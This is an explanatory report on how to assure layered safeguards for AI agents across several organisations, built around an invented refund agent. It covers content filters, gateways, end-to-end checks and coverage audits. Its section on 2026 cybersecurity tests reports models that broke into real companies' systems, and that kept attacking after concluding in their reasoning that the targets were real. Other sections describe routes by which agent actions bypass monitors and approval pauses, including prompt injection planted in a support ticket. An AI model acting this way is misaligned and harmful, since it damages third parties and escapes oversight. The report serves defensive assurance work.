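# Assuring layered defenses for AI agents when no one party sees every layer

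## The layers around an AI agent and what each party sees

An AI agent is a system in which a language model works through a task in repeated steps and acts through other software. For example, it can read a customer's complaint, look up the order and issue a refund. Companies that deploy agents usually put several safeguards around them, often run by different organisations: the company that hosts the model, a firm that relays the traffic, the business whose customers use the agent, and outside parties such as a bank. Assurance means giving good grounds for claiming that such a system is safe enough for its use. It is harder than usual here because no one party can follow a request from the customer's message to the refund.

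*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes the agent's loop as planning, acting with the available tools, observing the outcome, and starting again. The model does the planning. Software around it, called the harness, turns the model's output into actions and turns the outcomes back into input. This division matters for safety because a language model produces only text. To issue a refund, it writes a tool call, a short structured message that names a function and its arguments, and another program has to carry out the call. That leaves room for a check, and usually several, before the refund is paid.

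In this report, a layer is one safeguard that can stop, change or flag an agent's request, output or action. An effect is a change in the outside world, such as a payment or a deleted file. The stack is all the layers between a request and its effect, in their actual order. A layer's enforcement point is the place where it can stop an action.

### One refund, from message to payment

The running example is a refund agent at an invented online shop, and all its figures are illustrative. A customer writes that a €60 kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund. The shop's application combines the message with the shop's standing instructions, the order record and a list of tools, then sends everything to a gateway, a service run by a second firm that carries the shop's model traffic. Gateways can also inspect the traffic they relay. agentgateway's *Azure AI Content Safety* describes a proxy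 that sends the text to Microsoft's classifiers for harmful content and for jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its rules). If a score crosses the configured threshold, the proxy blocks the exchange and returns an error.

The bundle then goes to the model provider, whose filters scan it before the model reads it. The model either refuses or writes a tool call for a €60 refund. The provider scans that output, and the gateway relays the call to the shop, where ordinary code compares the amount with a limit of €200 per order. The code sends a payment instruction to the bank if the amount is below the limit and holds the refund for a member of staff if it is above. The bank's fraud check is an external validator, a check that an outside party runs on a proposed action or its result. If the bank accepts the instruction, it transfers the money. The outcome returns to the model as new text,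 and the loop repeats until the model tells the customer that the refund is on its way.

That makes five layers and four organisations, and the layers differ in what they can guarantee. Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, distinguishes hard enforcement, which is deterministic, from soft enforcement, which relies on a model's judgment and guarantees nothing. The €200 limit is hard, while the model's refusals and a prompt instruction never to refund more than €200 are soft. Baracaldo calls relying on such instructions "Pretty Please" enforcement and blames it for an incident in which a coding agent deleted a production database despite clear orders to change nothing. Microsoft's *Designing Secure Autonomous AI Agents with Defense in Depth* concludes that code, and never the model, should decide when a human must review an action.

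The layers also check for different things. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* lists hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm as the standard content categories, and a polite lie about a kettle fits none of them.

### Who sees what

The table shows what each party sees of the refund agent. The bank's row is part of the invented example, since what a real bank receives depends on the payment system.

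| Layer | What it sees | What it cannot see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusals (provider) | The text in its input: instructions, conversation, order record, tool results | Which filters surround it; whether the customer is telling the truth | Its own proposal, by declining to write the tool call |
| The provider's filters | Prompts and outputs of the hosted model; tool calls and results only where the product scans them | The shop's database; what the shop's code does with a call; whether money moved | A prompt before the model reads it, or an output before it leaves |
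| The gateway (second firm) | Model traffic that the shop routes through it | The inside of the provider's filters; payments that go straight from shop to bank | A request to the model or a response from it |
| The refund limit (shop's code) | The tool call and its amount, the order, earlier refunds | Why the provider's filters passed or blocked something; how the bank scores a payment | The refund, before the instruction reaches the bank |
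| The fraud check (bank) | Amount, receiving account, the shop's payment history | The conversation, the order, the fact that a model proposed the payment | The payment |

The provider's row depends heavily on product and settings. Microsoft's Foundry platform can scan at four points: the user's input, the tool call, the tool's response and the final output. For a model on its own, it scans only the input and final output. Scanning of tool calls and responses is still in preview and works only for agents built in Microsoft's agent service, so customers who run agents in their own application code don't get it. AWS describes a similar limit in *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK*. Its model-level guardrails check prompts and responses, but tool parameters, incoming external data and traffic between agents can pass unchecked.

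The table includes the model because people easily overestimate how much information it has about its surroundings. Under Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's Claude models should behave, the model has to work out what situation it is probably in and whom it is probably talking to. It cannot verify that a user who claims to be a nurse is one, and the business that deployed it often isn't following the conversation live. Filters are even harder for the model to detect, because it has to rely on text in its input that mentions them. AWS's sample code, for example, replaces a blocked tool result with a notice that a guardrail blocked the content, but a filter that has let everything through leaves no such notice. The model therefore has no good basis for being stricter when it is the only layer, or more relaxed when there are four others.

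### Why the view is split

Contracts partly explain why no party sees every layer. The shop has an agreement with each of the other three organisations, but the bank has none with the model provider and may not know that the provider exists. Agreements also assign responsibility without giving the parties access to each other's systems. For example, businesses that build on Claude accept Anthropic's usage policies and take responsibility for appropriate use on their own platforms, but this doesn't give Anthropic access to a shop's order records or the shop access to Anthropic's classifiers.

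Privacy protections also limit what investigators can see. Microsoft does not store prompts or completions for content filtering, which protects the user's privacy but makes it harder for an investigator to find out later what the filter scanned.

Commercial secrecy also limits what each party sees. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, when a safety classifier, a program separate from the model, declines a request, the customer usually gets a policy category and a sentence of explanation, and sometimes neither. Customers can have a declined request retried on another model, but Anthropic does not publish its default routing for each model, and customers find out afterwards which model answered. Its classifiers also decline requests that could help build competing models and requests that ask the model to reproduce its internal reasoning. A shop that wants to know why the model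 proposed a refund can get a summary of the reasoning, but not the full text. There is also a safety argument for secrecy, since publishing what triggers a classifier would help people get round it.

Some tools run on the provider's side. If the refund agent uses the provider's web search to look for a product recall, the provider runs the search. According to Anthropic's *Server tools*, the shop receives the call and its result but does not handle the execution. A gateway cannot intervene either. Opper explains in *Provider server-side tools* that its gateway forwards such tools unchanged and that the result comes back in the same response, so the gateway cannot act between the call and its execution.

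The parties keep separate logs with different conventions. Microsoft answers a blocked prompt with HTTP status 400, a web error code. Anthropic returns a refusal with status 200, the code for success, and puts the word "refusal" in a response field. A gateway that counted only error codes would record the blocked prompt and miss the refusal.

### Misses, false alarms and layers that are down

Defense in depth means using several layers in the hope that one will catch what another lets through. A miss is a harmful case that a layer lets through, and a false alarm is a harmless case that it stops. The shop's €200 limit misses a fraudster's request for €150 and holds up an honest customer's refund for a €340 armchair. Lowering the limit reduces misses but causes more false alarms. Provider filters have the same tradeoff. Anthropic warns that harmless cybersecurity work can trigger its cyber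 category and that beneficial life-science work can trigger its biology one. Extra layers make false alarms more likely for honest customers, who have to get past every layer too.

How much the layers protect in total depends on whether they miss the same cases, which has to be calculated separately. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, divides the agent into seven architectural levels, among them memory and tool execution, and states a theorem that a control at one level has zero power to detect an attack localised at another. The theorem leaves room for defense in depth because it covers only attacks localised at a single level, and many harmful requests leave traces at several. A bogus refund, for example, appears as a story in the conversation, an amount in the shop's code and a transfer at the bank. Chu's result is still a good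 reason to ask what each layer could detect before counting it as protection.

A layer can also be temporarily absent. It fails open if traffic still passes when the layer is down or gives no answer, and it fails closed if traffic stops. Microsoft documents that its content filter fails open, so a request completes unfiltered if the filter is down or cannot finish in time. The response carries the ordinary success code, and the only sign of the failure is an error message in one field, which Microsoft advises developers to check. The shop's limit might fail closed, holding every refund while the order database is unreachable, which would annoy customers but lose no money. Failing open may be sensible for a chat reply about opening hours.

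### The end-to-end argument

The differences between the layers raise the question of which to rely on most. Network engineers faced a similar question when deciding which jobs belonged to the network and which to the programs that used it. In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) argued that some functions require knowledge that only the application at the endpoints has, so the network cannot perform them completely. The network can offer an incomplete version, which may still be worth having for performance.

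Their main example is copying a file from computer A to computer B. The file can be damaged on A's disk, in A's memory, in the network, in B's memory or on the way to B's disk. Perfect transmission would prevent only the damage that happens in the network, so the file-transfer program should do its own check. After B has written the file, the program reads the copy back from disk, computes a checksum (a short number that depends on all the data) and sends it to A, which compares it with the original's checksum. If the two differ, the transfer starts again. With this check in place, a more reliable network reduces retries but doesn't make the result more correct.

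Local networks at M.I.T. used a checksum on each hop between gateways, so programmers assumed that transmission was reliable. But nothing protected the data inside a gateway. One faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million as it copied data between buffers. Over time it corrupted source files of an operating system, even though every hop passed its check, and the files' owners had to compare them by hand with old printed listings.

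Two of the paper's smaller examples apply to the refund agent almost unchanged. The first is duplicates. A network can suppress a message that it has itself delivered twice, but if an application gives up waiting and sends the request again, the second request looks new. Suppose the bank is slow to answer and the model writes a second call for the same €60 refund. To the gateway and the provider, this looks like a new and normal output, but the shop can recognise the duplicate because it keeps a record of refunds. The second example is acknowledgement. When a sender needs to know whether the recipient acted on a message, confirmation that it arrived is of little use, and only the target application can report that it acted. Likewise, a tool call clearing the gateway does not show that the refund was made.

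This suggests placing a check right before the effect, where the order, the amount and any earlier refunds are available. Such a check can catch a wrong amount whether it came from a lying customer, a confused model or a fault in the gateway. Software defaults don't always ensure that checks finish before the effect. In OpenAI's agent toolkit, checks on user input run alongside the model by default, so tools may already have run when a check triggers, though developers can choose to run the check first. OpenAI also provides an approval step that pauses the run before a tool executes. The check must also cover the relevant data. The sample code from AWS intervenes just before the tool call and can cancel it, but it submits only text parameters to the guardrail, so a refund amount in numeric form would not be checked. AWS recommends rules specific to each tool at this point, and a refund limit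 is one example of such a rule.

The analogy with file transfer is imperfect. A failed checksum only requires another try, whereas a payment to a fraudster may be impossible to recover. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) cites this irreversibility as a reason why intervening before execution is often safer than filtering afterwards. Checksums are also almost exact, while only some of the checks on an agent are. The shop's code can compare €60 with €200 without error, but it cannot establish that the kettle was broken. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a theoretical study of agent guardrails, similarly distinguishes between properties that a program can check from the data and judgments that only a fallible judge can make, such as whether a text contains personal information. Finally, the file-transfer threats were accidents, whereas a fraudster can learn the limit and ask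 for €199.

It is also somewhat unclear where the "end" is. Saltzer and colleagues called their argument a guideline, not an absolute rule, and warned that identifying the endpoints takes care. For the refund agent, the relevant knowledge is split between the shop, which knows the order, and the bank, which knows the receiving account and the pattern of payments. The stack needs both checks because neither can replace the other.

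Earlier layers are still useful. Even imperfect ones reduce the number of bad cases that reach the last check, much as a moderately reliable network reduces how often a file-transfer program has to retry. They also guard against harms that don't involve a payment, such as an abusive message to the customer, which the refund limit can't prevent. Finally, a layer outside the shop can protect against the shop itself. If a bug in the shop's code removed the €200 limit, only the bank would still have both a reason to check the amount and the power to stop the payment. Saltzer and colleagues similarly accepted encryption by the network, on top of the application's own, as a safeguard against an application that leaks data. Moors, in *A critical review of "End-to-end arguments in system design"*, goes further and makes trust a criterion for where to place a function.

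## Stating the claim and deciding who answers for what

No evidence could refute the claim that "the agent is protected", because it leaves open what the agent is protected against and how well. A shop that had paid a hundred fraudulent refunds could still make this claim by pointing out that its filters had stopped a thousand more.

Nuclear security has faced the same vagueness. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, objected to discussing a guard force's "effectiveness" without specifying the threat, since a force that would beat three well-armed attackers may be no use against ten. Nuclear regulators avoid this problem by setting a design basis threat, which specifies the number and capabilities of the attackers a site must be able to defeat. They then assess the site with computer models and mock attacks. Bunn adds that choosing the threat is a political matter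 because it determines how much operators pay and how much risk everyone else has to accept. The shop makes a similar choice on a smaller scale when it decides how much refund fraud to tolerate.

### A claim about the refund agent

A checkable claim has to name the effect that must not happen, the adversary, the deployment, the period and the frequency that its owner can tolerate. For the refund agent, with figures that are again illustrative, it could read as follows:

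> From 1 January to 31 March, the refund agent, running on the listed model version, gateway settings and refund code, will pay about 40,000 refunds without staff approval, and no more than 4 of them will be wrongful. A refund is wrongful if the order does not exist, the shop has already refunded it, the amount exceeds what the customer paid, or the money goes to an account other than the one that paid. The adversaries are customers and software acting for them. They can write anything in the chat and know about the €200 limit, but have no access to the shop's systems and no help from its staff. The shop expects up to 400 attempts.

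The definition of "wrongful" refers only to facts that someone can look up afterwards, so it leaves out false reports of broken kettles, which no layer can check. The shop still loses money to these reports, so it should state the exclusion beside the claim. Otherwise a manager or an insurer may assume that the figure of four covers all fraud.

The adversary includes software because a program can try a thousand versions of a story overnight, and Reid and colleagues report that consumer agents are starting to use companies' customer services. The claim does not cover dishonest staff, because an employee who can edit order records could make a wrongful refund look rightful. The list of versions and settings ties the claim to one deployment. If the provider retires the model in February, evidence about the old model no longer supports the claim, and the shop has to gather new evidence or withdraw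 the claim.

Frequency needs the most care because it has two possible denominators. Four wrongful refunds are 1 in 10,000 of all refunds but 1 in 100 of the attempts. The 1 in 100 is the joint miss rate, the share of harmful cases that every layer in the stack lets through. Suppose a forum post about the shop brings 4,000 attempts instead of 400. The layers work as well as before, but about 40 wrongful refunds get through. The shop's claim would now be false if it had promised only the 1 in 10,000. A claim that covered only the 1% miss rate would still be true, even though the shop lost ten times as much. With a limit of €200 per refund, the worst-case loss rises from €800 to €8,000 a quarter, provided the limit works.

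### Who answers for which duty

A claim alone doesn't oblige anyone to act. Reid and colleagues argue that every agent needs an identifiable party that answers for its actions, the business process it carries out and the guardrails around it. For the refund agent, that party is the shop, which chose to deploy it and holds the contracts. The shop can delegate duties, but each one needs a named party responsible for it.

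| Duty | Who answers for it | What that party does | An assumption that leaves a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | The shop | Checks the order, amount, account and earlier refunds before every payment | The shop drops its check of the receiving account because the bank surely looks at that |
| Detection | The gateway firm for model traffic, the shop for payments | The firm reports bursts of blocked messages within an hour; the shop compares refunds with orders every day | The firm thinks the shop watches the dashboard; the shop thinks the firm will ring |
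| Response | A named manager at the shop, with a deputy | Cuts the agent off from payments and asks the bank to recall transfers | Everyone who sees the alarm supposes that someone closer to the payments has acted |
| Notice of changes | Whoever makes the change | Tells the shop before changing a model, filter, threshold or fraud rule | The provider posts a notice on its website, and nobody at the shop reads it |

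These gaps can occur without anyone being especially careless. Suppose the gateway blocks 300 messages from new accounts in an hour one Friday evening. The gateway firm's engineers see the burst on a dashboard that the shop can also open, so they assume the shop knows. The shop's staff have gone home believing the firm will call if anything serious happens. On Monday they find that a few more messages got through and the agent paid.

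The duty to notify others of changes is the hardest to assign, because the party that makes a change often can't tell that it matters. For example, a bank that relaxes its fraud rule for payments under €100 may not know that a language model is proposing some of those payments.

How far the shop can enforce a duty depends on whose system it concerns. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that the interacting agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent and can impose any control it likes. Under federated governance, several organisations accept a shared set of rules, and each gives up the power to act alone on the whole system. In open environments, agents interact with unknown agents and no one has authority over both, so protection depends on voluntary standards and public infrastructure. The deploying organisation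 has fewer of the controls within its reach at each successive tier.

That framework concerns agents that deal with other agents, and the shop has only one, but the question of who can act also applies to layers. The shop can change its own refund code right away. It can demand an hourly report from the gateway firm only if the contract provides for one. It cannot make a customer's agent prove whom it acts for, because that would require identity standards that no single shop can create. The shop cannot rely on a duty in the table that it has no means of enforcing, so the claim has to hold without that duty or list it openly as a condition, which is the idea behind assume-guarantee contracts.

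### When more guards mean less care

Dividing the work among several parties carries a risk even when all of them are competent. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, experts urged the US Congress to post more guards at nuclear facilities. Sagan (2004) warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that this could backfire, for reasons Ghaffarzadegan sets out in *How a System Backfires*. An added guard may be working for the attackers. Guards who know others are on duty may slacken, which Sagan calls social shirking. Managers who feel safer may take on more dangerous work, which he calls overcompensation.

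Shirking is also a familiar problem outside nuclear security. Norman's *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004) cites NASA's Genesis spacecraft. More than 100 people took part in its reviews, but it crashed, apparently because technicians had installed switches upside down. Norman suspects that fewer reviewers would have been more likely to catch the fault. That is a guess, since nobody knows how carefully a smaller group would have looked.

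Sagan illustrated shirking with a simple model, which Bunn describes. A lone guard is 75% effective, and each extra guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards are then 60% effective each, and if they miss attacks independently, together they stop 84% (1 − 0.4²). Five guards at 15% each stop only about 56%, and six stop none. Bunn replied that the result depends on how strong the shirking is, and that nobody had public data on that. If each extra guard instead multiplies the others' effectiveness by 0.85, the total rises to about 92% at five guards, then declines. With a factor of 0.95, it rises to nearly 100% and stays there for any force of plausible size. Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, also thought that the pitfalls had received too much emphasis. In Ghaffarzadegan's simulation, shirking alone made extra guards inefficient but did not reduce security.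 It did serious damage only in combination with infiltrators.

For AI agents, the argument applies to the people who configure the defenses. They might put less effort into a text classifier if they know a second one is running, although the classifier itself would not change. An engineer at the gateway firm who knows that the provider also filters for jailbreaks has less reason to spend a week tuning the gateway's threshold. Overcompensation carries over even more easily. For example, the shop hears that the bank has improved its fraud check and raises the refund limit from €200 to €500.

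Explicit assignment is the standard remedy for shirking, and it plausibly helps because people find it harder to leave a job to others when they are named as responsible for it. The research on guards supports this only indirectly. In Ghaffarzadegan's simulation, security recovered when managers' ability to control the guards grew along with the number of guards, but better control works there by keeping infiltrators out and has no direct effect on shirking. Bunn points to the two-person rule for nuclear weapons, under which nobody handles a critical task alone, and notes that a very small force may not have enough people to follow it. Extra guards can therefore help when a rule defines their role. Explicit assignment does not prevent overcompensation, since a manager named as responsible for the refund limit can still raise it to €500.

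### A model that counts on other safeguards

Some of a language model's reliance on other safeguards is deliberate. Claude's constitution tells the model that it is not the only safeguard against misuse, since Anthropic and the businesses that build on Claude have their own. There is a good case for this attitude, though it might count as shirking in a human guard.

A model that acts as if it were the last line of defense will refuse many honest people. Suppose that of 1,000 customers who ask for a refund, five are fraudsters. A very strict model turns away four of the five, along with 100 honest customers. If the shop's code and the bank would have stopped three of those four anyway, the model has prevented only one additional fraud while needlessly refusing 100 people. Without those other checks, the same refusals would prevent four frauds. How strict the model should be therefore depends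 on the other safeguards, and the model can't easily find out what they are. Whoever removes a safeguard has to answer for the cases the model was leaving to it.

The model's developer may also rely on safeguards outside the model. When Anthropic announced the constitution in January 2026, it warned that Claude's outputs might not always live up to the document, and it listed safeguards against misuse among the other methods it was pursuing. Such mutual reliance is sensible as long as somebody tracks both sides. If the filter team loosens a threshold because the model is careful, and the model's trainers accept more borderline answers because the filters are good, each team is relying on protection that the other has reduced.

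### The 2026 cybersecurity tests

Sometimes a developer removes the other safeguards on purpose. Anthropic regularly has its models attempt capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a fictional company's network and retrieve hidden information. Irregular, a firm that tests models for AI labs, built some of the environments. To measure what the models could do, Anthropic ran them without the classifiers and monitoring it uses with released models. This left the models' own safety training and the isolation of the test environment as almost the only safeguards for real systems.

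The evaluation machines had a live internet connection, although Anthropic believed that the environment was sealed and told the model in its prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding with its partner and a misconfiguration that neither company knew about. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* likewise describes the access as unintentional. The name that Irregular's engineers had invented for a target company also matched a little-known real domain, though they thought it belonged to nobody. Neither post explains exactly what the misunderstanding was, which matters for the remedy because a written agreement can clear up a misunderstanding, but only a test of the connection will reveal a wrong setting.

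Because of the shared name, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company's systems in four separate runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but it continued the attack. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One was at a security company, whose infrastructure the model then entered. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and got into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that the target was real.

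Routine monitoring did not catch the three incidents. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own records. The review covered 141,006 runs and found the incidents within a day. Anthropic notified Irregular and the affected organisations on July 27 and disclosed the incidents publicly on July 30. The earliest dated from April, and the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed anything.

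The review missed a fourth incident. Anthropic had searched the runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, using an AI agent to speed up the work, but the search left out a set of transcripts that turned out to have internet access too. The scope of the review thus depended on the kind of belief that had just proved unreliable. Staff found the missing transcripts in August while assembling material for METR, an independent evaluation organisation that was due to examine the incidents. Anthropic reported on September 9 that the transcripts included a January case in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents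 and no others as serious.

By then Anthropic had also revised its view of the causes. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, largely because the models kept describing the real internet as a simulation. In September it concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue, and had been reckless. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model's behaviour hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The missing safeguards also mattered. In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers on its released model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it had studied in depth. A new monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning convinced it that nothing real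 was at stake.

Irregular puts such incidents at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. The shop's claim allows wrongful refunds at about that rate. The rate is reasonable when each wrongful refund costs at most €200, but much too high when each failure is a break-in at a company that never agreed to take part.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic concedes that it had depended mostly on one safeguard, the setup of its test environment, when it needed several. It paused its cybersecurity tests and added a classifier that watches for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags an action, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to running tests without internet access by default, verifying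 this before each evaluation, confirming that the exercise has a solution, and monitoring runs as they happen.

One item on the list is that testers should write "You should not access the internet" in prompts rather than "You do not have internet access". If the isolation fails, the second sentence becomes false and gives the model a reason to treat real systems as fake. The first still applies when the connection is open, so it can serve as a separate layer, though a soft one.

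Irregular plans a clearer process for agreeing each exercise's set-up and assumptions with its customers. OpenAI and Meta had also reported that their models reached real systems during Irregular's tests, and The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem* notes that the firm gave no total number of incidents. Outside experts found its account thin. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, complained that its post gave no dates, no named owners for the fixes and no criteria for outsiders to verify them. Anthropic's list is more specific and makes the testing organisations responsible for checking their own isolation, but it does not identify who at Anthropic confirms before a run that they have done so.

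## Finding the actions that no layer checks

The shop's claim allows four wrongful refunds in a quarter, whichever way the agent pays them. The refund limit supports this claim only for payments that go through it. If the agent can send a customer money another way, the claim can be false even when the limit works perfectly.

Computer security has an old rule about this called complete mediation, usually credited to Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, which requires a system to check every access to whatever it protects. The component that does the checking is called a reference monitor. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) holds its own monitor for AI agents to the three traditional requirements: every action must invoke the monitor, whatever it checks must be unable to tamper with it, and it must be small enough for people to verify.

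The €200 limit easily meets the requirement that a check be small, since an engineer can read its code in an afternoon. Nobody can verify a classifier with billions of parameters that way. Resistance to tampering depends on where a check runs. Son (2026), in *Governed MCP*, objects that many safety libraries run in the agent's own process with the same privileges, so code in that process can skip or overwrite the check without exploiting any bug. The shop's limit would have the same weakness if the agent could run its own code in the program that enforces the limit.

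The hardest requirement to meet is complete mediation, which means that every action invokes the monitor. Hempel and colleagues note that a check on tool calls covers only the tools a developer has declared. A script that the agent writes and runs can act without another tool call. Complete mediation is therefore an assumption about how the deployment is set up, and an auditor has to test it.

### Listing the routes

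An audit is best done by starting from the effects and working backwards. For the refund agent, the main effect is that a customer receives money or something worth money. The auditor then lists every route to that effect. A list of every program and person with credentials for the shop's bank account is a better starting point than an architecture diagram, which shows only the routes that somebody designed and may omit a script that everyone has forgotten.

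Next, the auditor labels each route. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) offer useful labels in *guardscope*. A route is "checked" if it crosses an enforcement point, "prevented" if something outside the policy, such as a network rule, blocks it, and "bypassed" if neither applies. A route is "conditional" if the label depends on the configuration, which the auditor then has to look up. Coverage is the share of routes to an effect that cross an enforcement point.

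The last step is to confirm the marks using a source that does not depend on the layers. A layer logs only the actions that reach it, so an action that bypasses the layer leaves no entry in its log. For refunds, the shop can use the bank statement, which lists every payment whether or not the shop's code recorded it.

### What guardscope measured

guardscope is a tool that carries out this kind of audit on agents that run commands and call tools. Toyoda and colleagues list 15 paths from an agent's decision to its effect. Three of them are calls to tool servers, which are separate programs that offer tools to an agent. The calls can travel over HTTP, the web's standard protocol, or over two kinds of local connection. Other paths include starting a new program, connecting directly to the internet and delegating to a second agent. The team derived the list from real agent software and had two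 AI models propose and criticise candidates. Nobody has shown that the list is complete.

They then worked out which paths a control would check from each of eight placements. The last placement is the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles every program's requests to open a file or a network connection.

| Where the control sits | Paths it always checks, out of 15 | What it can read |
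|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 | Nothing |
| Gateway for HTTP tool calls | 1 | Content of the calls it relays |
| The same gateway, with direct outgoing connections blocked | 1 | Content of the calls it relays |
| Gateway for all tool servers, with direct outgoing connections blocked | 3 | Content of the calls it relays |
| The harness's own permission system | 5 | Tool name, arguments, session |
| Permission system plus HTTP gateway | 5 | All of that, plus the content of relayed calls |
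| Policy engine inside the agent's process | 5 | Argument values |
| Operating-system kernel | 13 | File names, network addresses, process history |

A plain gateway thus checks only the tool calls that the agent sends through it over HTTP. Five paths bypass every placement above the kernel:

- A tool's code, running inside the harness, opens a file or a connection itself.
- The agent passes a request to a helper program on the same machine, which acts on it or relays it.
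- The agent gives a job to a scheduler, which runs it later.
- A background process keeps working after the call that started it has ended.
- A tool server sends a request back into the harness.

No combination of the higher placements catches these five. Adding a gateway to a permission system gives more detail about calls the permission system already checks, but coverage stays at five paths, so a stack with many layers can have the same gaps as a stack with one.

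To test this analysis, Toyoda and colleagues ran a fixed set of 15 actions under each placement, using real products such as Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit. A test program replayed the actions without a language model, so a model's choices could not affect the results. Before each run, the program tried an action that the policy had to refuse, and it continued only if the control refused the action and logged the refusal. A separate sensor recorded what the kernel did, and the researchers checked the control's log against this record. They accepted a refusal only if the kernel's record showed no trace of the action.

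Seven of the 15 actions were tool calls. The other eight wrote files, started processes, opened network connections or accessed credentials. The plain gateway recorded decisions only for the HTTP tool calls. Blocking direct outgoing connections stopped two network actions, and the kernel's record confirmed this. A permission system and a gateway together checked all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions took effect unchecked.

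The kernel-level product, ActPlane, checked seven of those eight actions, killing one and allowing six. It missed the eighth, a network message of a type it does not monitor, and all seven tool calls. A control in the kernel could in principle check 13 paths, but a product checks only the events its developers have connected it to. ActPlane and a permission system would together have left one of the 15 actions unchecked, though the researchers did not run that combination.

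The experiment's 15 actions used only four of the 15 paths, which is a major limit. Of the five paths that bypass everything above the kernel, it tested only the first. The remaining entries in the table are based on plausible reasoning about where traffic flows, but a company should test the paths its own agent can take. "Checked" also doesn't mean that the control made the right decision.

### Seeing more actions or seeing their content

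The table also shows that placements covering more actions reveal less about what each action contains. Monitoring in the kernel can detect that a program on the shop's server has connected to the bank, but not whether the requested amount is €60 or €6,000. The shop's refund code can read the amount but cannot detect connections that bypass it. Kernel records are also noisy because they include programs unrelated to the agent. Most of the deployed systems that Toyoda and colleagues classified use the placements with narrower coverage.

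The kernel's view also ends at the edge of the machine, so it misses tools that the provider runs, such as web search.

Hempel and colleagues reduce the tradeoff by running the whole agent inside a virtual machine and checking the few channels that lead out of it. Their monitor, KAIROS, decrypts web traffic as it leaves, so it can read a request's content whether a tool call or a script produced it. A written policy settles most cases. The monitor holds the doubtful ones until a second model or a person decides, and the agent often keeps working in the meantime.

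KAIROS cut attackers' success rate from 47.0% to 2.7% on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in material that the agent reads. The agent still completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. With a stricter version that refused every doubtful action, the agent completed only 42.7% of legitimate tasks.

KAIROS requires that the virtual machine have no way out except through the monitor. The monitor also treats the connection to the model provider as internal, so a tool that the provider runs could act on the outside world without passing through the monitor.

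### A withdrawn claim of full coverage

A claim that a layer checks every action is reliable only if the list of paths behind it is complete. Son built an operating system with a gateway for tool calls inside its kernel. The first version of the paper claimed that the gateway checked 100% of 123 paths. Son withdrew that claim in July 2026, after a rebuilt test found 59 paths from agents to the system, of which the gateway checked 43. Ten of the other 16 needed no check because they only read harmless information or touched nothing protected. The remaining six reached protected resources without a check, and included ways to fetch data and send messages.

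The gateway covered all 20 registered tools, so an audit that counted only tools would have reported 100% coverage. It would have missed the gaps, which were in requests that programs make directly to the operating system.

By the same recount, coverage is 73% of all paths, or 88% of the 49 that need a check. Neither percentage measures how safe the system is, because an attacker may need only one open path. Son's list of the six open paths is more useful, since it shows which ones to close. The checked paths are not fully safe either, since the complete gateway let through 7 of the 37 dangerous calls in a benchmark of 101 tool calls.

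### Approval steps that do not hold everything

An action can also bypass a working check. Developers often build agents with ready-made frameworks, many of which can pause the agent until a person decides whether to approve an action. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six frameworks. Five, including LangGraph and OpenAI's toolkit, could pause before an action. In all five, the pause stopped only the branch of work awaiting approval, while an action in a parallel branch went ahead.

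Suppose the model handles the €340 armchair by making two calls at once, a refund that needs staff approval and an email telling the customer that the money is on its way. The email goes out while the refund is waiting for approval. If staff then reject the refund, the customer already has the shop's promise in writing. A parallel call that paid out money would do more damage.

Khan ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows on LangGraph. All 577 actions that ran in parallel with the approval request in the same step took effect during the pause, so reviewing requests faster would not stop such actions. No actions in later steps took effect during the pause.

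Khan also ran four live models in LangGraph, 300 times each. In 215 of the 1,200 runs, a consequential action took effect while the approval was pending. The rate ranged from zero for a DeepSeek model to 44% for GPT-4o. Khan had placed the consequential action in the branch beside the approval step, so it was bound to take effect before approval whenever the model wrote the risky combination of calls. The experiment therefore mainly measured how often models write that combination on tasks chosen to encourage it.

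The combination was much rarer on τ-bench, an independent benchmark of customer-service tasks. The two models tested there usually took consequential actions one at a time, though GPT-4o issued two or more together in 9 of 52 cases. Newer models may behave differently. The frameworks would still let the parallel action through if a model produced such a plan, whether on its own or because an attacker had misled it. In another test, Khan hid an instruction to issue a refund in a support ticket. Four models produced the risky combination in 121 of 400 runs, and the refund went through during the pause every time.

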